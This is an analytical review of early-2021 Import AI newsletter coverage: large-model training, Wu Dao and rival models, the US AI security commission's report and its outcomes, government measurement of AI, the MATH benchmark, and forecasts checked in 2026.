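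The high cost of training large models also gives developers a reason to seek savings. In *Import AI 237*, Clark reported on TeraPipe, a method for training models too large for one chip. Developers can split such a model's layers among many chips, but later chips then sit idle waiting for earlier ones. With TeraPipe, a chip can pass on its results for the start of a text while it works on the rest, because no token in GPT-3 depends on later ones. Researchers from Berkeley and Duke used TeraPipe to train a GPT-3-sized model five times as fast as the best comparable method. They measured this on one cluster of 48 Amazon machines, so Clark's headline claim of GPT-3 at "5X the speed" was a little broad. He saw TeraPipe as a sign that researchers had begun to work on "the machines that build the AI machines".

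### How long would a lead last?

If training was becoming routine engineering, other organisations would soon catch up. Participants had discussed this at a workshop on GPT-3 on 14 October 2020, which Tamkin and colleagues wrote up in the paper that issue 236 summarised. One participant compared models like GPT-3 to particle accelerators, since both need many specialised teams. Others suggested that developers "may only have a six- to nine-month advantage" before someone could reproduce their results. They thought the leaders should use that time to set norms for everyone else.

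The estimate is vague. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so nobody outside knows who gave it or how many agreed, and the paper doesn't explain how the speakers arrived at it. Van der Merwe wrote in his newsletter summary that participants expected such models to be "widely reproduced" in six to nine months, which is a much stronger claim than the original estimate that others could reproduce them.

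### Wu Dao

BAAI presented Wu Dao 1.0 in March 2021. More than 100 scientists from Chinese universities and institutes had worked on it under Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, according to Synced (2021), a site that covers AI research. It was a set of four projects:

- Wen Yuan was a language model with 2.6 billion parameters. BAAI planned to expand it to 100 billion later in the year.
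- Wen Lan linked images with text, much as CLIP does, and learned from 50 million image-text pairs.
- Wen Hui, with 11.3 billion parameters, was for more open-ended work such as writing poetry.
- Wen Su was for predicting the structure of biological molecules.

According to *Large Language Models for Chinese*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Wen Yuan matched or beat GPT-3 on tasks in Chinese and English. It is very unlikely to have done so on every task with about a 67th of the parameters, and GPT-3 had learned mostly from English. Tsinghua University describes three small early apps built on Wen Lan, including one that finds song lyrics to go with a picture. BAAI was also discussing uses with Alibaba, the search company Sogou and the state news agency Xinhua, among others.

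The most useful piece for other developers may have been FastMoE, free software for building mixtures of experts, which BAAI released as part of Wen Su. Google had built its Switch models with its own tools and for its own chips, but FastMoE worked with PyTorch, which many researchers already used, and ran on various kinds of hardware. He (2021) reports in Synced's article that it trained such models 47 times as fast as an ordinary PyTorch version.

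Wu Dao 2.0 followed on 1 June. *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion* (Du, 2021) reported that it had 1.75 trillion parameters and that BAAI called it the world's largest model. News reports called it ten times larger than GPT-3. But BAAI had trained it with FastMoE, according to Tech Newsday's *China Launches A More Advanced GPT-3 Model* (2021), so the comparison has the same flaw as the one with Google's model.

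Neither issue 239 nor issue 241 of Import AI mentions Wu Dao, but Clark had already covered one part of it, Wen Yuan. GovAI, a research centre, identifies Wen Yuan with CPM, a Chinese language model that Clark wrote about in issue 226 in December 2020, more than three months before BAAI presented Wu Dao 1.0.

### Testing the six-to-nine-month estimate

OpenAI had published the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020. Counting from there, others should have caught up between late November and late February. The closest candidates of early spring fell well short:

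| Model | Developer | When public | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| M6 | Alibaba and Tsinghua | March 2021 | 10 billion dense; 100 billion with experts |
| EleutherAI's models | EleutherAI | March 2021 | up to 2.7 billion |
| Wu Dao 1.0 | BAAI | March 2021 | up to 11.3 billion |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | about 200 billion |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion |

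M6 impressed Clark in issue 239 because it was a non-English model on the scale of some of the largest English ones. He expected an era of several gigantic models, each magnifying some cultures and minimising others, and wondered whether Tsinghua's students would get to use M6. Its team had built the 10-billion-parameter version on Nvidia's published training code, so Chinese developers were using American software as well as their own. The team reported results mainly for that version, not the 100-billion-parameter one.

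Eleven months after GPT-3, PanGu-α became the first of these models to match it in dense parameters. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 247*, headlined the news "Finally, China trains its own GPT3", but noted that Huawei's team had trained the model on far fewer tokens. Its training therefore used much less compute than GPT-3's. A sceptic quoted by VentureBeat compared such models to ever taller buildings, which set records without advancing the science.

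The estimate was therefore a few months too short. It is more accurate if counted from the October workshop, since PanGu-α came a little over six months later, but OpenAI's head start had begun well before then. Van der Merwe's stronger version was clearly wrong. In January 2022, more than a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper, Clark (2022) described replicating the model as "extremely difficult" in an *Import AI 279* item on an open research project that was attempting it.

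The underlying worry was still sound. By June 2021 companies in France and Russia were also training smaller models of this kind. VentureBeat, still describing Clark as OpenAI's policy director, cited his term for this spread, "model diffusion". There was more time to set norms than the workshop had feared, but only months more where the best-funded organisations were concerned.

### The forecasts in 2026

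The five years in Catanzaro's forecast ended in February 2026. Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so the forecast is hard to check directly. NVIDIA's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing* gives about $12 million for GPT-3, and SiliconANGLE (2026) gives about $150 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than three years after GPT-3. If costs kept rising at that pace, a single run would have passed a billion dollars in about 2025. Catanzaro was probably right, although both figures are outside estimates and may count different things.

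In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that nobody could sustain the growth in compute for long, noting that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much as a landmark model of 2012. Two years later, the research group Epoch AI still projected growth, with a median projection that the hardware for the most expensive model would cost $140 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2024). Epoch's Jaime Sevilla called this "a naive extrapolation".

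Catanzaro's prediction about parameters was less accurate. In autumn 2021 he said the field was on track for single models with 100 trillion parameters by 2023, AIwire (2021) reported. No leading model came close. Developers found that they could often get a better model for the same money by training a smaller one on more text.

Mixture of experts has become a standard design for very large models. LabIndex's *Switch Transformer*, a brief catalogue entry, lists Mixtral, DeepSeek and Gemini among the Switch Transformer's successors. The design appeals partly because training is no longer the main expense. SiliconANGLE puts the cost of running GPT-4 for its users at $2.3 billion within two years, 15 times the cost of training it. A model that uses only some of its parameters needs less computation for each token it produces, although all the experts still take up memory. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese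 model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. Its router sends each token to eight experts and Mixtral's sends each to two, whereas Google's Switch Transformer used only one.

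## The US security commission's report and the effort to measure AI

On 1 March 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) warned in its final report that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years. Congress had created the commission in 2018 as an advisory body. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Matthew van der Merwe covered the report a week later in his policy section of Import AI. Clark's own policy writing that winter was mostly about how governments could measure AI, which he saw as groundwork for governing it.

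### What the commission asked for

Congress had asked the commission to study military risks, ethics, research, training, data and international competition, according to NSCAI's *Preface*. Members of Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 commissioners. They included Andy Jassy, who was about to become chief executive of Amazon, Oracle's chief executive Safra Catz, and senior AI executives from Google and Microsoft. The commissioners unanimously approved the final report, which runs to about 750 pages and comes with draft laws and executive orders.

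Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The armed forces and intelligence agencies had only a few small AI programmes, and the commissioners thought the government was neither spending enough nor organised well enough to stay ahead of China.

The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* proposed doubling non-defence funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies $2 billion in 2022. BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* left out the word "annually", which made a sixteenfold rise over four years sound like a twofold one. The commissioners also wanted at least $8 billion a year for defence AI research. Schmidt and Work called the combined $40 billion a "modest down payment". They worried that only a few big companies and powerful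 states would be able to afford the most important research. Clark expressed a similar worry when he wrote about industrialization.

Reviving American chipmaking would take "perhaps $35 billion" more. Most of the world's advanced chips came from a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking by building factories and slowing China's progress. To slow China, they proposed export controls coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the photolithography machines that print the smallest circuits.

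The commissioners also wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with shared digital systems, faster purchasing and staff who understood software. They thought the biggest obstacle was a shortage of skilled people, so they proposed a new academy for digital civil servants, a civilian reserve of technologists, and immigration reform. But they let the Pentagon set its own performance goals for readiness, which makes it hard to check whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

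The commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they judged that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if they were well designed and tested and if a human commander or operator authorised their use. They expected Russia and China to ignore a treaty, and nobody had a technical way to verify compliance. Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told the BBC that the report was "shocking and frightening" and could lead to the spread of weapons that decide whom to kill.

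On nuclear weapons, though, the commissioners wanted the United States to declare that only humans can authorise their use, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They admitted that nobody could verify these promises either, but thought they would still make countries less afraid of one another. That reasoning seems to apply to other weapons too. The commissioners most likely treated nuclear weapons differently because the nuclear promise only restated American policy, while a ban on autonomous weapons would have meant giving up something the Pentagon wanted.

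Arms control experts had discussed the danger of escalation with the commission in November 2020. They feared that if commanders on both sides relied on AI, a battle could move too fast for people to follow and end in the unintended use of nuclear weapons. They asked for automated "tripwires" to block any escalation that humans had not approved, and for talks with Russia and China. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reports that the commissioners adopted all their proposals in some form.

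### The argument about China

Many critics objected to the commissioners' use of a contest with China to justify their plans. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compared this reasoning to Cold War claims of a "gap" in bombers and missiles. The article argued that the commissioners wanted to harness private companies for military purposes, which would make the United States more like China. It also predicted discrimination against Chinese scholars and an arms race that would take money from medicine and climate work. Salon (2021) pointed out that the report never uses the term "AI arms race", though much of the press coverage did.

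Many of the commissioners' employers had bid for government AI contracts, so they may have stood to gain from the recommendations. Amazon was also challenging a $10 billion Pentagon award to Microsoft in court. Schmidt was among the first investors in Clark's company, Anthropic. He later funded a successor to the commission, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which has described technology platforms as "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore". AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* argues that companies use this logic to resist antitrust and privacy rules. These interests are a good reason not to take the commissioners' word on how urgent the recommendations were, though they don't make the recommendations wrong.

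The commissioners had answered some of the criticism in advance. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". They wanted to cut ties only in key sectors, said they were not calling for a state-directed economy, and proposed a regular dialogue with Beijing that would include joint work on climate change and natural disasters. They wrote that China's research worried them only because the country was under a single-party authoritarian regime that threatened American interests. Schmidt and Work added that China was using AI for surveillance and repression.

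Given these passages, The Nation's prediction that the top research universities would become "outposts of the Department of Defense" was exaggerated. The fear for Chinese scholars was more reasonable. The commissioners wanted to attract more of China's best researchers while also tightening visa checks and scrutinizing research collaborations more closely, and it is hard to do both well.

Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". According to the strategy chapter, however, the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, though by a shrinking margin. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told a Senate committee that a country's ability to spread technology through its economy matters as well as its ability to invent it. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) found China "far from being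 a science and technology superpower" by that standard. His finding weakens the commissioners' case for alarm about China, but it fits their complaint that the US government was slow to use technology that American companies had already built.

The framing did have a practical use in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article blames the race story for undermining international cooperation.

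### What van der Merwe selected

Van der Merwe summarised the report in issue 239, in a section that Clark edited. He covered military readiness, autonomous weapons, research funding, chips, the workforce, and a Technology Competitiveness Council that would coordinate policy from the White House. He was more specific about immigration than the report's executive summary, listing proposals to give green cards to everyone who earns a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an American university and to double the number of employment visas.

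He summarized the report without adding an opinion. He relayed the warning that the United States "risks being overtaken in technology" but did not say by whom, and he never named China. He also left out the export controls, the nuclear declaration and the proposed talks with Beijing, so a reader could have mistaken the report for a domestic spending plan with a section on weapons.

Van der Merwe wrote that, for those weapons, the commission wanted to reaffirm a policy of involving human judgement "in any decision to kill". That sounds stricter than the commissioners' own condition that a human authorise the weapon's use, which could be read as letting a commander authorise a weapon once and leave it to choose its targets. He also gave the chip investment as $32 billion, and corrected it to $35 billion the following week.

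The omissions are a little surprising, because he had recently supported similar ideas. In issue 234, he covered proposals for governments to build trust over military AI by sharing information and limiting its role in nuclear weapons systems. Under the label "Matthew's view", he wrote, "This sounds very sensible to me".

Clark did not comment on the report in issues 239 or 240, but in issue 231 he had written about the kind of export controls the commissioners wanted more of. The Chinese chip startup Enflame had just raised $278 million from Tencent and other investors, and Clark argued that American attempts to kill China's chip industry had had the "rather predictable effect of pouring jetfuel" on it. In issue 239 he noted that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, needed the same sort of people as Google and Facebook but would struggle to pay as much, a problem the commissioners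 had also found in Washington.

### What became of the recommendations

Some of the commission's proposals were law before the final report came out, because it had been sending them to Congress since 2019. A former spokesperson told The Batch (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*) that lawmakers had put 19 of them into the 2021 defence act, the yearly law that sets military policy. Clark had welcomed that act in issue 230, writing that the government was "finally getting serious" about AI, though he regretted that big measures usually had to be attached to a larger bill. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, took three technology posts in the Biden administration in March. Van der Merwe reported the appointment in issue 240 without mentioning that Matheny was a commissioner.

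The commission got most of what it wanted on chipmaking. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. It also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories through the end of 2026, according to ITIF's *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment Credit* (2024). Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. The commission was not solely responsible for these measures, since President Biden had backed a $37 billion plan the week before its report appeared.

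Export controls followed in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own limits on equipment exports in 2023. In December 2025, however, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

The research money did not arrive on schedule. In May 2024, a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer was still asking Congress to work towards $32 billion a year, and the government is very unlikely to have reached that level by 2026. Immigration reform went worse. The House of Representatives voted in 2022 to exempt people with science and engineering doctorates from the limits on green cards, but the CHIPS Act did not include the exemption. In September 2025, the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which many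 technology workers use. Biden never set up the Technology Competitiveness Council.

The proposal on nuclear weapons was more successful. In its next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop", as the commissioners had asked, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon revised its rules on autonomous weapons in 2023 but did not ban them, and drafts of the 2027 defence act would add further provisions.

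As for readiness, the Atlantic Council (2026) reports that the US armed forces used AI in at least two operations, in Venezuela and Iran. That is more than a few small programmes, but this doesn't show that the Pentagon has fixed its purchasing or trained its staff, or that it can tell when a system is reliable.

Clark's complaint about stapled legislation still applies. Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the yearly defence act. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. Clark had wanted governments to do this kind of work outside the armed forces as well.

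### Clark's case for measuring AI

Companies that build AI know far more about it than the governments that might regulate them. In issue 240, Clark described this as an information asymmetry and hoped that governments would start paying for technology assessment within a few years. Better tracking of AI's progress would help outsiders understand it and help the field develop better norms. He made this argument at length in August 2021, in a paper with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone on how governments should monitor AI.

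His working example was the AI Index, the yearly Stanford report he co-chaired. The 2021 edition, its fourth, covered technical progress, research papers, government investment, and the diversity of university faculty and new PhDs in about 200 pages. It reported that the cost of training an image classifier on ImageNet using rented computers had fallen from about $2,000 in 2017 to $7.43 in 2020. Over the same period, the largest models became much more expensive to train. A government would need to follow both trends to understand who could afford to train which kinds of models.

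Clark regretted in the same issue that there were few standard tests for bias. This shortage weakens his proposal as well as the data, because officials who rely on what researchers can already measure will learn a lot about cost and accuracy but much less about whom a system harms.

The OECD's working group, which Clark had joined, was going to measure computing power. In issue 234, Clark explained that AI's growing need for compute was dividing "haves" from "have nots" at every level, from researchers with or without a good graphics card to entire countries. In 2023, the OECD published a blueprint for national AI computing plans and acknowledged that governments still had little data on how much AI computing power they had.

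Clark's hope for government assessment of AI came true fairly quickly. Britain set up an institute to test advanced AI models in November 2023, and the United States soon set up its own. By then, Clark worked at a company whose models the institutes would be testing. He had argued for government assessment publicly before the company existed, but the company still had an interest in how governments chose to measure AI.

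Good measurement also needs tests that last. Google's system beat SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, in the last days of 2020, when the tests had been in use for less than two years. In issue 230, Clark called SuperGLUE "Solved (perhaps too quickly)" and pointed to Dynabench, a platform with tests that were still far from solved.

### How long MATH lasted

Ten weeks later, Clark thought he had found a test that AI systems would not soon master. MATH, from researchers at Berkeley, consists of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must work out how many different pairs he can choose. He can choose six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows, so the answer is seven.

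The best version of GPT-2 got 6.9% of the problems right. GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, scored about 5% when given only a few worked examples, but it lacked the extra mathematical training that the Berkeley team gave GPT-2. The team estimated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. Clark introduced MATH as an area where "just scaling things up doesn't help" and wrote that "we're a long, long way from solving it".

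Fifteen months later, in June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. It was based on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that itself scored 8.8%. Google raised the score to 33.6% by training PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and having it write out its reasoning step by step. The rest of the gain came from having the model solve each problem many times and choosing the most common answer. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering.

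Clark was right that adding parameters would not be enough, but he misjudged how long the test would last. The Berkeley team's estimate had the same flaw, since it assumed that only model size would change. MATH lasted three and a half years, roughly twice as long as SuperGLUE. Even when tests last that long, a government needs people who keep making new ones, and that need supports Clark's proposal better than any single test he recommended.

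### Two forecasts for 2026

Van der Merwe's section in issue 231 included forecasts from a tournament on Metaculus, a site that combines people's estimates of the chances of future events. Two of the median forecasts were for 2026.

The forecasters expected Alphabet, Google's parent company, to be worth $2.6 trillion in December 2026, about twice its value when they made the forecast. They were probably far too cautious. Alphabet passed $3 trillion in September 2025 and $4 trillion in January 2026, so it would have to lose more than a third of its value to end the year at the median forecast. Inflation since 2021 accounts for only a small part of the difference.

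They did better on supercomputers. Their median forecast for the combined speed of the world's top 500 was about 20 exaFLOPS, where one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The total rose from about 2.4 in November 2020 to 13.8 in June 2025, growing roughly 46% a year. At that rate, it would have passed 20 in the middle of 2026 and reached about 24 by November, so the forecast seems to have been nearly right. But the list includes only machines whose owners submit results. The companies with the largest AI clusters mostly don't, so the total now leaves out much of the computing power used for AI.
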